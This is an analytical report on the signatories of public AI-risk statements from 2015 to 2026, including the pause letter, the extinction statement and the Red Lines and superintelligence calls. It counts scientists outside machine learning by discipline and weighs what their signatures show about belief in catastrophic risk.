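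Most of the people the paper names work in computing, but a few do not, and their reasons varied as much as everyone else's. Peter Reiner, a professor of neuroethics at the University of British Columbia, worried that a few companies were becoming more powerful than most countries. Alejandro Bernardin, a postdoctoral researcher in a computational biology laboratory in Chile, was generally optimistic about work but feared that one big company could end up with all the jobs and all the money. Steve Petersen, a philosopher at Niagara University, does research on the risk from superintelligence, so he probably did have catastrophe in mind. From the list alone, we would count Reiner and Petersen equally as scientists outside machine learning who signed a warning about AI, and we would leave out Bernardin because his entry names no field.

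The 37 respondents may not be representative of everyone who signed, partly because the response rate was low. Someone with reservations about the letter might welcome a chance to explain them, which would make the signers look more divided than they were. Many of the dated interviews also took place in late April and May, after weeks of public criticism, when respondents may have been more comfortable stressing present-day harms. But people with strong fears often want to talk about them, which would make fear look more common than it was. The sample also came from the early signatories, so we can infer little from it about the 30,000 or so who signed later.

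The study shows that several serious researchers signed the letter even though they didn't want a pause and extinction wasn't their main concern. To find out whether most signatories felt this way, researchers would need to survey a random sample of them and ask directly about catastrophic risk.

### The cited researchers who objected

Some of the letter's sharpest critics had warned about AI for years. The letter cites twelve works to support its opening claim about profound risks, and within days Reuters reported that four of the researchers who wrote them had objected. Three of the four, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, had co-written "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a well-known 2021 paper about the risks of large language models. None of the four is among the 1,377 early names.

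Mitchell, then chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Reuters that the letter took questionable ideas for granted and promoted priorities that suited the institute's supporters. She said that ignoring the harm AI was already doing was a privilege that some people didn't have. Bender called some of the letter's claims "unhinged". In a joint statement quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, Mitchell, Bender and their co-authors on the paper agreed that it was time to act, but against companies that were already exploiting people and concentrating power. They dismissed the letter's "powerful digital minds" as imaginary.

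Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist at the University of Connecticut, is a more revealing case, because she had published on AI and existential risk, yet her absence from the list might suggest that she wasn't worried. The paper of hers that the letter cites argues that present-day AI could affect decisions about climate change, nuclear war and other threats to humanity's existence. She objected that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks". She also thought it "pretty rich" that Elon Musk had signed a letter warning about misinformation, given what others had documented on Twitter since he bought it, and she complained that Twitter's policies were directly hurting her laboratory's research.

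Tegmark replied that citing people only meant claiming that they endorsed the sentence in question, not the whole letter. That fairly describes how citation works, but it doesn't fully answer Dori-Hacohen, because the sentence is about systems with human-competitive intelligence and her point was that the danger doesn't depend on them. The institute had a better answer to the charge that it ignored present harms. In its FAQ, the institute called discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power deeply concerning, and listed policies against them that it had supported. The critics could reasonably reply that the letter gave these problems much less space than it gave to digital minds.

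Other cited researchers had no such complaint. Stuart Russell, Tegmark and Michael Cohen all signed, and Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, told Reuters that it was sensible to consider unlikely events with devastating consequences. So the cited researchers disagreed about the letter, even though the organisers had picked only a dozen works to support one sentence.

Other objections were about the letter's vagueness. Mitchell said it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The institute suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as the measure and pausing runs above some threshold. That is workable, but the letter people had signed does not specify it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, similarly complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". His company had the most to lose from a pause, so he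 also had a commercial reason not to sign. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) reported that he and many other leading figures who had not signed the pause letter signed the extinction statement in May, which did not include a call to stop work.

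## The 2023 statement on extinction risk

The extinction statement is one sentence. Its first half reads "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and its second half puts this "alongside other societal-scale risks", with pandemics and nuclear war as the examples. Anyone who signs it accepts that AI poses some risk of extinction and that the world should work on reducing it. The statement gives no probability or date, doesn't explain how AI could cause extinction, and proposes no law, pause or research programme. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that it also doesn't specify who should act, and that its introduction was more than twice as long as the statement.

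The statement gives no probability, so people with very different estimates can sign it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand might well call it a global priority, since a thousandth of eight billion lives is eight million. Someone who puts it at one in two can also sign, whether they expect the danger in five years or in a hundred. But a person who believes in the risk might refuse because they think nobody can do much about it, or because other problems seem more urgent.

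The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war is vague too. "Alongside" could mean that AI deserves as much effort as the other two, or only that it belongs in the same group of problems. The phrase "other societal-scale risks" also groups extinction with dangers that would probably leave most people alive, so a quick reader could think the sentence is about large disasters in general.

The statement does not claim that AI, pandemics and nuclear war are equally large risks, but its publicity was worded less carefully. The Center for AI Safety used the phrase "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War" in the headline of its press release. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, told *New York Times* readers that the signers wanted society to treat AI as a risk "on a par with" pandemics and nuclear wars.

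Even so, a sceptic would find the sentence much harder to sign than the 2015 letter, because someone who dismisses the risk of extinction has no obvious reason to call reducing it a priority. LeCun signed only the 2015 letter. The sentence also leaves out the other worries and demands that gave people more reasons to sign the pause letter. A signature on it is therefore the best evidence of the three that the signer takes catastrophic AI risk seriously, if the signer read it literally.

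### What the organisers wanted

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who was then an assistant professor at Cambridge, initiated the statement, according to his testimony to a committee of Canada's parliament, recorded by openparliament.ca. He also told the committee that extinction from AI had been a taboo topic for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared that talking about it would hurt their careers.

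The Center for AI Safety, which published the statement, says on its page that it aims to open up discussion and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures take some of the most severe risks seriously. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Researchers who worry in private may keep quiet because each thinks the others would laugh. A public list of respected names can end that silence, even if it doesn't change anybody's mind about AI.

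Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, announced the statement on LessWrong in a post titled *Statement on AI Extinction*. He wrote that he hoped the statement would bring the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of ideas people can discuss without seeming extreme.

If Krueger was right about the taboo, the first AI researchers to sign took a professional risk, which makes their signatures better evidence of conviction. This probably applies less to philosophers and physicists, whose careers don't depend on what machine-learning researchers think of them. The risk must have fallen considerably for everyone once Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies were at the top of the list, and later signers may also have signed partly to appear alongside them.

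Hendrycks told the *New York Times* that the statement was kept short to unite experts who might disagree on specifics, according to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*. He expressed a stronger view in an email quoted in ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, writing that AI "poses serious risks of human extinction" and that the public deserved to know what was at stake. Krueger's view is stronger still, judging by the title of his later essay, *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), which borrows the statement's opening words but changes "global" to "overriding".

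So the organisers wrote a sentence weaker than their own beliefs so that more people would sign it. That is a sensible way to write a joint statement, but it means we can't assume the signatories shared the organisers' beliefs.

The Center for AI Safety has since described its aim more ambitiously, writing in *AI Safety Newsletter 65* that the 2023 letter was "intended to establish a consensus about risks from AI". A list of signatures cannot show a consensus, because it records only agreement.

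### How names reach the list

According to its press release, the Center confirmed signatures by email or through personal contact. People who fill in the form on its page must confirm through a message sent to the address they gave. This is stricter than the Future of Life Institute's process when it released the pause letter, and the list contains no obvious jokes like that letter's Xi Jinping entry. The Center does not mention checking job titles, though most of the signers are prominent enough that a false title would be easy to spot.

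The list is also far shorter than the pause letter's, with about 690 names in the copy of the Center for AI Safety's page archived in October 2024, compared with more than 30,000. Anyone can fill in the form, yet nearly all the names belong to professors, executives, officials, AI company staff or people with some public profile, so the Center evidently publishes only some of the signatures it receives. More physicists may therefore have signed than the list shows.

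The count below uses the October 2024 copy because later copies can be much less complete. For example, a January 2026 copy of the Center for AI Safety's page has the same sentence but shows only 50 names. The October 2024 copy ends at a "Show More" button, so it may also be missing a few names.

### Scientists outside machine learning on the list

The count is this report's own and covers people with an academic or research post, following the coding rule set out earlier. If a post names several fields, the first usually determines its discipline. A post partly in AI, computer science or data science does not count as outside machine learning. Engineering posts don't count either, because engineering is not among the disciplines in the definition. The third column shows how many of these people were already on the Center for AI Safety's archived page of 31 May 2023, the day after the release.

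| Field named in the entry | October 2024 | Already there on 31 May 2023 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics and astronomy | 18 | 17 | Martin Rees, Priyamvada Natarajan, James Crutchfield |
| Biology | 9 | 3 | Kevin Esvelt, David Haussler, Paul Rainey |
| Chemistry, climate, materials and nuclear science | 4 | 4 | Mamuka Matsaberidze, Alan Robock, Andrew Briggs, Ju Li |
| **All natural scientists** | **31** | **24** | |
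| Medicine and public health | 15 | 7 | Stephen Luby, Vernon Louw, Jill Rudkowski |
| Mathematics and statistics | 9 | 7 | Jacob Tsimerman, Will Fithian, Dennis Hejhal |
| Psychology and cognitive science | 9 | 7 | James Pennebaker, Helena Matute, Stephen Grossberg |
| Economics | 7 | 6 | Anton Korinek, Jason Abaluck, Eva Vivalt |
| Political science | 5 | 4 | Margaret Levi, Robert Trager, Michael Findley |
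| Law | 8 | 6 | Martha Minow, Gabriella Blum, John Armour |
| Philosophy, ethics and religion | 26 | 21 | David Chalmers, Daniel Dennett, Hilary Greaves |
| Other social sciences, humanities and arts | 19 | 13 | Hugh Gusterson (anthropology), John Jeffries Martin (history), Sinan Aral (management) |
| **All scientists outside machine learning** | **129** | **95** | |
| Academics with no field in their entry | about 70 | about 50 | Peter Singer, Avi Loeb, Laurence Tribe |

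The 129 scientists outside machine learning are just under a fifth of the signers. Most of the others are AI researchers, computer scientists, company staff, officials and campaigners. Roose described the first 350 or so signers as "executives, researchers and engineers working in A.I.", which left out many of them. The archived page from the next day lists about 375 people, and a quarter of them are academics with titles in other disciplines.

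Philosophy is the largest single discipline outside computing. Twenty-three signatories have philosophy in their titles, compared with 18 for physics and astronomy together. The same row of the table also includes three people with posts in ethics or in religion and ethics, and its total of 26 nearly matches the number of natural scientists on the whole list.

The 31 natural scientists make up about 4.5% of the names. They were about 5% of the early list for the 2015 letter and about 3% of the early copy of the pause letter, or 10% of its first 100 entries. By this measure, natural scientists were no more prominent in 2023 than in 2015. But the percentage also depends on how many other people signed. The extinction list includes dozens of employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose signatures lower the share of physicists regardless of what physicists believe.

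The extinction list covers a wider range of sciences than the early 2015 list, on which all six natural scientists were in physics or astronomy. It has nine biologists, a chemist and a climate scientist. It also has 15 people from medicine, in fields from infectious disease to haematology, while the early 2015 list had none. These numbers are still very small for such large fields, and the list does not include the figures needed to calculate what share of each field signed.

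The Center's press release named physicists, philosophers, economists, legal scholars and several other groups among the signers. The counts show that this was plainly true for most of the groups, but for others only one or two signers had titles that named the field. On 31 May 2023, only Robock's title named climate science, only Li's named nuclear science, and only two, those of Luby and the epidemiologist Leonid Chindelevitch, named infectious disease. The Center may have counted people by what they work on, which would add others, such as the climate writers Bill McKibben and Andrew Revkin. But neither is listed as a climate scientist, and the press release's plural "climate scientists" suggests more than one.

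### Entries that could go either way

Several people are borderline cases. The count excludes Eric Alm, Marc Sommer and José del R. Millán, who hold posts in biological, biomedical or electrical engineering. Including them would raise the total for biology and medicine from 24 to 27. It also excludes Tulio de Oliveira, a professor of data science and bioinformatics at Stellenbosch, because data science is so close to machine learning. Li is included, but his chairs in nuclear science and materials science both also cover engineering, so a stricter coder would drop him. Dean Mobbs, a professor of cognitive neuroscience, is counted as a biologist but could be counted as a psychologist. The row for other social sciences, humanities and arts is the least certain, because it includes posts in management, media studies and technology policy that another coder might classify differently.

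Changing all of these decisions would move the total by perhaps ten people. The roughly 70 academics among the "Other Notable Figures" whose entries give no field make a much larger difference. Many are well known and could be coded by reputation. This would raise philosophy from 26 to at least 30, because Singer, William MacAskill, Toby Ord and Huw Price are philosophers. It would also bring physics and astronomy to at least 20, because Loeb ("Professor of Science") is an astrophysicist and Álvaro De Rújula ("Researcher, CERN") is a theoretical physicist. The group also includes the ecologist William Ripple and the cardiologist Eric Topol.

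If all of these people worked outside machine learning, the total would be about 200. The actual number must be somewhat lower, since at least one of them, the Turing Award winner Joseph Sifakis, is a computer scientist. So between 129 and about 200 of the roughly 690 people on the list are scientists outside machine learning, and natural scientists are a minority of them.

Some people also drop out of the count for their discipline because their listed posts changed. Erik Brynjolfsson counted as an economist in 2015, but this list gives his post at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Anthony Aguirre counted as a physicist on both earlier lists, but is listed here only as executive director of the Future of Life Institute. The physics total now excludes both Aguirre and Tegmark, who were prominent in the earlier campaigns. It is therefore a little more informative about physicists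 outside the organisers' circle, although it still includes Rees, a co-founder of CSER.

### The Center's two labels

Some signatories labelled "Other Notable Figures" work in AI, so counting the whole group as outside the field would misclassify them. They include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Tomas Pfister, who is listed as head of AI research at Google Cloud. The label also covers nine academics in computer science. One of them, Mehran Sahami, chairs the computer science department at Stanford, and another, Hengjin Cai of Wuhan University, is deputy director of a committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence.

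Conversely, six of the 129 people in the table have the label "AI Scientists". They are two mathematicians (Lionel Levine and Ansgar Steland), two people in medicine, an economist and Grossberg, whose chair is in cognitive and neural systems. Most of them probably do work on AI despite their titles, and Grossberg has studied neural networks for decades. The Center also gives the label to Angie French, whom it lists as director of marketing science at Meta.

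The labels seem to record the Center's judgement of whether a signatory is an AI expert. The Center doesn't explain how it decides, and readers can't reproduce the labels from the signatories' titles. The count uses the labels only for academics whose entries name no field, and assumes that those labelled "AI Scientists" work on AI. This assumption is sometimes doubtful. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for example, has published widely in philosophy.

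### Who was there at the start

The list of signatories nearly doubled between 31 May 2023, the day after the statement's release, and October 2024. Scientists outside machine learning made up a quarter of the names on the archived page from 31 May, but about 11% of the roughly 310 added later. The number of physicists and astronomers rose from 17 to 18, with the addition of Berndt Mueller of Duke, and the number of people with philosophy in their titles rose from 20 to 23. Biology and medicine grew most, from 10 people to 24.

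If physicists had mostly learned of the statement from the news, we would expect more of their names to appear over the following months. The timing suggests that they heard about it before the release, from the organisers or from colleagues who already knew. This fits ABC's report that the Center had persuaded major figures in the industry to come forward. Alternatively, more physicists may have signed later and the Center left them out, perhaps because it already had enough.

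The order of the names also seems to suggest this, at least at first. On the archived page, nine physicists and astronomers appear in a row, from Natarajan at Yale to Crutchfield at Davis. Further down are seven economists and lawyers in a row, then ten philosophers (six by title and four by reputation), and then seven people, six of whom have psychology in their titles. These runs are very unlikely to be chance. We would expect them if somebody had written to physics departments one week and philosophy departments the next, and the Center had added the names as the replies came in.

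But sorting could also have produced the runs. When Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher of science, joined the list after May 2023, his name went between those of two other philosophers, David Wallace and Price. On the archived page, two biomedical engineers and two epidemiologists are listed together. By October 2024, they were in a stretch of 24 entries. Half of these list medicine, biology or biomedical engineering, and several others belong to executives of health technology companies. The Center must have inserted new names next to similar ones. If it had done the same before the release, the list would show runs by field no matter how people had been recruited.

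Within the medical stretch of the list, five of eleven consecutive entries are people at Duke University: a biomedical engineer, a professor of AI, two academics with no field named, and Mueller, a physicist listed far from the other physicists. This looks more like colleagues telling one another about the statement than like a mailing to a discipline. It is only one cluster, but sorting by field cannot easily explain it.

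The Center does not say on its page or in its press release whom it invited or how it chose them. The evidence suggests at most that the first signers from each discipline probably came through organised invitations and personal networks. An invited physicist can believe the statement as firmly as one who came across it alone. But the number of physicists on the list depends partly on how many the organisers asked, so the presence of 18 physicists and one chemist is not a sign that physicists worry more than chemists do.

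### What signers said they meant

Bruce Schneier, a well-known expert on computer security, gave the fullest explanation of any signer outside machine learning, and in it he partly retracted his endorsement. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023), written two days after the statement's release, he said he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction at all. The Center lists him only as a lecturer at the Harvard Kennedy School, so he is among the academics with no listed field.

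He had thought the point of the statement was to compare AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons. He put all three "in the same bucket", as risks worth taking seriously but not panicking over, and considered spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics "a really low bar". He was surprised when the *New York Times* and the BBC put extinction in their headlines. He admitted that he should have paid attention to that word and that he should learn not to sign group statements.

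Schneier's reading of the statement is hard to defend, because the sentence is about mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI", which makes sense only if that risk exists. Still, the comparison takes up half of the sentence, and a busy reader who supports more work on AI safety could easily take it as the main point. Schneier reads technical and legal documents for a living, so if he could sign without noticing that he rejected the premise, others could have done so too.

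He did worry about catastrophe. The month before, he had argued in a talk that humanity was becoming too powerful for its systems of government, and that new technologies such as AI and synthetic biology could turn bad incentives and hacking into disasters for society. In a 2018 book, he had described fear of AI as more a mirror of our own society than a sign of the future. Yet in his post he wrote that people should worry about catastrophic risk from AI and robots, because they act directly on the physical world and because a single flaw can expose every system of the same kind. His signature therefore reflects a real belief in catastrophic AI risk in the broad sense, which includes harm on the scale of a pandemic, but it is not evidence that he feared extinction.

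Schneier also endorsed a guess about the other signers, made by Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan in a joint reply criticising the statement. They wrote that most signatories probably believed runaway AI was "a way off yet" and would require a scientific advance that nobody could anticipate. They concluded that the harm AI was already doing deserved more weight. The passage Schneier quotes gives no evidence for the guess, though it may be right about many signers, since the statement gives no date and is compatible with long timelines. The signers include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and many people who were trying to build very capable systems as fast as they could.

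Few physicists, biologists or philosophers seem to have explained their signatures in public. Rees did, and his worry about cascading failures in power grids and the internet is close to Schneier's position, though Rees did not disown the word "extinction". Steve Petersen, the philosopher who studies the risk from superintelligence, signed this statement too and probably meant it literally. Philosophers such as Price and Ord had worked on existential risk for years before 2023 and are unlikely to have overlooked what the sentence was about.

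These few cases are a poor guide to what the other signatories believed. People with doubts have more to explain, so they are probably overrepresented among those who explained their signatures publicly. One retraction among about 690 names is compatible with nearly everyone else having meant what they signed, but also with dozens having misread the statement and never said so.

Signers who took the word "extinction" seriously could still have had different causes in mind. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, who had criticised the pause letter for tying the danger to human-level AI, was listed as a signer of the extinction statement by 31 May. The statement does not specify how intelligent the AI would have to be, so she could sign it without abandoning that criticism. A signer who fears that AI will make nuclear war more likely can agree with the statement as fully as one who fears a machine takeover.

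Moshe Vardi's name is missing from the archived page but appears on the October 2024 copy. The statement gives no timeframe, so he could sign it and still believe that doomsday was not imminent. The October 2024 copy also lists Schneier, who had written sixteen months earlier that he did not believe in the risk the statement describes.

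## Statements since 2025, and who signed more than once

In September 2025, Moshe Vardi signed at least his fourth public statement on AI, after the 2015 letter, the pause letter and the extinction statement. Many other signatories also appear on several lists, and two statements from autumn 2025 extend the record for some of them to ten years. Both go further than the extinction statement by calling for government prohibitions.

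### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported the launch on 22 October 2025. The institute's own pages date the statement to September 2025 and the press release to March 2026, but the release is clearly the text from the launch.

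The sentence people signed does not define superintelligence. The introduction above it describes AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), requires only "most" tasks. A ban based on the second definition would cover more systems, and probably sooner.

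A signer needs to believe only that nobody yet knows how to build superintelligence safely, or that the public has not agreed to it. The introduction lists human extinction last, after economic obsolescence, loss of freedom and risks to national security. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt explained his support partly by complaining about AI that grooms children and serves advertisements. Stuart Russell called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. His reading is mild, given that the text contains the word "prohibition", but the two conditions give him some basis for it. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible could also sign, since they would expect to lose nothing from the ban. A signature here is good evidence that the person wants restraint, but weaker evidence that they believe in extinction risk than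 a signature on the extinction statement.

The total grew quickly, from a little over 800 at the launch to 32,214 when the blogger Zvi wrote *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*. The statement's own site has shown 71,390, and a page of the Future of Life Institute showed 134,015 in 2026. People sign online, and the institute applies the same email checks and staff review as for its other letters. It also added 5,000 names from an identical petition by Ekō, a campaign group. The larger totals therefore measure support among the public, not among scientists in particular.

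The press release mentions five Nobel laureates and names four of them: the physicist Frank Wilczek, who signed the 2015 letter; the astrophysicist John Mather; the economist Daron Acemoğlu; and Beatrice Fihn, who led the campaign against nuclear weapons that won the 2017 Peace Prize. The fifth is evidently Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 physics prize for his work on neural networks. Hardin names no physicians, chemists or biologists.

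The organisers seem to have chosen the names in the release mainly for their political and religious range, from Steve Bannon and Susan Rice to evangelical leaders and a papal adviser. The Center for AI Safety probably meant this kind of breadth when it called the signers the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, summed up the launch by saying that "experts want to ban it". Some experts certainly do, but the signers don't represent those who didn't sign.

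### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

A month earlier, on 22 September 2025, three non-profit organisations (The Future Society, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety) had released the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The call asks governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on "red lines", meaning things that AI systems must never do or that people must never use them for. It leaves the choice of lines to governments, but its suggested prohibitions include AI control of nuclear weapons, the design of biological weapons, mass surveillance and the impersonation of people.

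Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reported that the call cites engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and the growing difficulty of keeping AI under human control. Anyone who wanted even one firm international rule could sign, so a signature alone does not show which danger the signer had in mind.

More than 200 people had signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines at its launch, including ten Nobel laureates in physics, chemistry, economics and peace. Its front page prominently lists John Hopfield, who shared the physics prize with Hinton, and Jennifer Doudna, who won the chemistry prize for her work on gene editing. Neither counts as a natural scientist under this report's coding rule, because their listed university posts name no field. Coding laureates by their prizes instead would fix this, but it would also classify Hinton as a physicist.

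The organisers list their initial signatories separately from people who joined later. Apart from the famous names on the front page, there are about 225 initial signatories on the Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* page. About 17 are scientists outside machine learning, and only three of those are natural scientists:

- Christopher McKee, an emeritus professor of physics and astronomy at Berkeley
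- Nicola Marzari, a professor of physics at Cambridge
- Mamuka Matsaberidze, a professor of chemical and biological technologies in Tbilisi

Coding by reputation would add at least two materials scientists, Francesco Stellacci and Michele Ceriotti, both at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne.

Very few of the initial signatories list a post in medicine. Namkug Kim is a professor at the Asan Medical Center in Seoul, and Ricardo Mexia sits on an advisory body of the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control. The longer list includes Darren Ting, who chairs a research committee at the Royal College of Ophthalmologists. By contrast, nearly 40 of the initial signatories work at Google, OpenAI or Anthropic.

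The organisers do not explain on the signatories page whom they invited. Four of the initial signatories are current or emeritus professors at EPFL, and a fifth is the president of a student-style group called Safe AI Lausanne. It looks as if people in one city told each other about the call, much as with the Duke cluster on the extinction list.

### Statements from 2026

In 2026 many more scientists outside machine learning signed statements about AI, but mostly about its effects on their own subjects. The clearest example came from mathematicians in June, when Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues (2026) published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed. It warns about plausible but wrong proofs, missing credit for human work, and technology companies steering research. One of its recommendations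 to policymakers is "Don't believe the hype". It also raises warfare and mass surveillance, but not extinction.

The Leiden Declaration's *Signatories* page has 4,440 names, many of them confirmed by email or by ORCID, a system of identifiers for researchers. Only nine people on the extinction list have posts in mathematics or statistics outside AI. The declaration shows that thousands of researchers in and around one discipline will sign a statement about AI if it reaches them and addresses their work. The difference in numbers doesn't show that mathematicians are unconcerned about extinction, since they were not asked about it in the declaration, which also had the backing of their main international body.

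Their comments also show that people can sign even a text this specific for very different reasons. Valeria de Paiva signed in support of open publishing and thought it was too late to stop AI. Takis Konstantopoulos, a professor at Liverpool, feared that only people who could pay for the best AI tools would be able to do mathematics.

Economists released their own statement on 13 July. Its more than 200 signers included AI researchers, technology leaders and 16 Nobel laureates, according to Sunil (2026), in *Nobel Prize winners, former Google CEO sound alarm on AI*. They expected a bigger economic change than the Industrial Revolution in far less time, and warned of large job losses. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised the statement, titled "We Must Act Now", according to 凤凰网科技's *诺奖得主等200多位专家发声明* (2026), a Chinese article based on Bloomberg's coverage.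 Brynjolfsson and Agrawal were among the early signers of the 2015 letter, and Brynjolfsson and Korinek signed the extinction statement. The same economists often organise such statements, whether the subject is extinction or jobs.

The appeal from natural scientists that came closest to addressing catastrophic AI risk was mainly about nuclear war. In July, three laureates in physics and chemistry, David Gross, W. E. Moerner and Brian Schmidt, warned against ever letting AI decide on its own to use nuclear weapons (Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, *Appeal Nuclear Disarmament*, 2026). Their appeal built on a 2024 declaration about nuclear weapons signed by 104 laureates, whose signatures should not be counted as support for a statement on AI. Later that month, laureates met near Rome to discuss AI and nuclear war and called for global safeguards (Dumont, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future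 of Humanity*, 2026).

*Pacing the Frontier*, also from July 2026, differs in that its signers are employees of AI companies. It may be useful evidence of opinion inside the industry, but not of what physicists, doctors or economists elsewhere believe.

### The same people across the lists

Of the 112 early signers of the 2015 letter printed in *AI Magazine*, 37 (about a third) are also on the October 2024 copy of the extinction list. At least 14 of the 112 also signed the Red Lines call.

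The scientists outside machine learning signed again more often. Seven of the thirteen on the early 2015 list signed the extinction statement: Aguirre, Tegmark, Rees, Price, Greene, Brynjolfsson and Krakovna. But five of these seven had co-founded the Future of Life Institute or CSER. Of the eight scientists on the early list who had founded neither, only Greene and Brynjolfsson signed again. All three natural scientists who signed again, Rees, Tegmark and Aguirre, were co-founders. Wilczek and Soljačić were not co-founders and did not sign again, and Hawking had died in 2018. With so few people this could be chance, but it suggests that much of the scientists' apparent persistence comes from the organisers' own circle.

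The table shows confirmed signatures for selected scientists, grouped where their records match. Each person's field is the one in which they were first listed or are best known. Only the extinction list is complete enough to justify a "no". In the other columns, a blank may mean that the person signed but is listed among thousands of less prominent names.

| Scientists | 2015 letter | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Red Lines | Superintelligence |
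|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthony Aguirre (physics) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Organiser |
| Max Tegmark (physics) | Yes | Yes | Yes | | Organiser |
| Huw Price (philosophy), Viktoriya Krakovna (statistics) | Yes | | Yes | Yes | |
| Martin Rees (astrophysics), Joshua Greene (psychology), Erik Brynjolfsson (economics) | Yes | | Yes | | |
| Frank Wilczek (physics) | Yes | | No | | Yes |
| Marin Soljačić (physics), George Church (genetics), Nick Bostrom (philosophy), Margaret Boden (cognitive science), Ryan Calo (law) | Yes | | No | | |
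| John Hopfield (physics) | | Yes | No | Yes | |
| Steve Petersen (philosophy) | | Yes | Yes | Yes | |
| Priyamvada Natarajan, Berndt Mueller, Christoph Weniger (physics and astronomy) | | Yes | Yes | | |
| Christopher McKee (physics), Mamuka Matsaberidze (chemistry), Emanuel Adler (political science), Eden Lin (philosophy) | | | Yes | Yes | |
| Nicola Marzari (physics), Jennifer Doudna (biochemistry) | | | No | Yes | |
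| John Mather (astrophysics), Daron Acemoğlu (economics) | | | No | | Yes |

More than 60 of the roughly 225 initial signatories of the Red Lines call had already signed the extinction statement, including eight of the 17 or so scientists outside machine learning. Matsaberidze, the only professor of chemistry on the extinction list, was one of only three natural scientists among the initial Red Lines signatories two years later. There are so many chemistry professors that the organisers of the two lists are very unlikely to have found him independently.

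People like Matsaberidze may sign repeatedly because they have held the same view for years and look out for new statements. Organisers may also write to people who signed last time. Organisers and signatories do overlap. David Krueger, who initiated the extinction statement, signed the Red Lines call, and several staff members of The Future Society, which helped to organise the call, had signed the extinction statement. Both explanations are probably true to some extent, but the lists don't show how much each contributes.

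A second signature is some further evidence of what an individual believes. McKee signed the Red Lines call after two years of public argument about the extinction statement, so he probably had not signed the earlier text carelessly and come to regret it, as Bruce Schneier did. But people who sign repeatedly don't always agree with what they sign. Vardi mostly disagreed with one of the letters he signed. Repeat signatures add almost no evidence about a discipline, because McKee is still one physicist, and adding up the physicists on every list would count him at least twice.

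### Why a missing name is not a change of mind

The best example is Wilczek, who signed in 2015, did not sign the extinction statement in 2023, and signed the call for a prohibition in 2025. His absence from the 2023 list doesn't show that he had stopped worrying. He had written about the danger with Hawking, Tegmark and Russell before the 2015 letter, in an article that CSER's *Complacency in the face of AI risk* introduces as about "very plausible risks". The simplest explanation is that he held much the same view throughout, and in 2023 he either didn't see the extinction statement or had some reason not to sign it.

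Hopfield similarly signed the pause letter and the Red Lines call but not the extinction statement. Toby Walsh, the AI professor who had called Elon Musk's warnings alarmist, signed in 2015 and again for the Red Lines call, but he didn't sign the extinction statement either. Bostrom's absence from the extinction list is even harder to interpret as doubt, since he wrote *Superintelligence*, the book that did most to make the subject known.

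The two letters of 2023, published about two months apart, provide another check. Of the eight physicists and astronomers among the first 100 names on the pause letter, only four signed the extinction statement. The other four are unlikely to have changed their minds in that time, especially as the second statement committed signers to less.

Soljačić and Church were on the early 2015 list but not the extinction list, and neither has a confirmed later signature, so the lists don't show what they think now. Yann LeCun was already rejecting the fear of extinction within weeks of signing the 2015 letter, so even his absence from the extinction list doesn't reflect a change of mind.

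### What each wording attracted and repelled

The heads of AI companies are the clearest case of people who would sign one text but not another. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei all signed the extinction statement, and the Center for AI Safety put them first among its notable signatories. The press release for the prohibition names none of them. According to the prohibition's introduction, which presents this as a concern, many leading companies have the stated goal of building superintelligence. By signing, these three men would have asked governments to forbid their own companies' main project. A company head could fear extinction and still refuse, out of self-interest or because they trusted their own company to build superintelligence more safely than a rival would. The difference between the two lists is therefore evidence of what these people wanted done, but it shows little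 about how large they thought the risk was.

The Red Lines call was easier for people in the industry to accept. It did not ask anyone to stop building more capable systems, and senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

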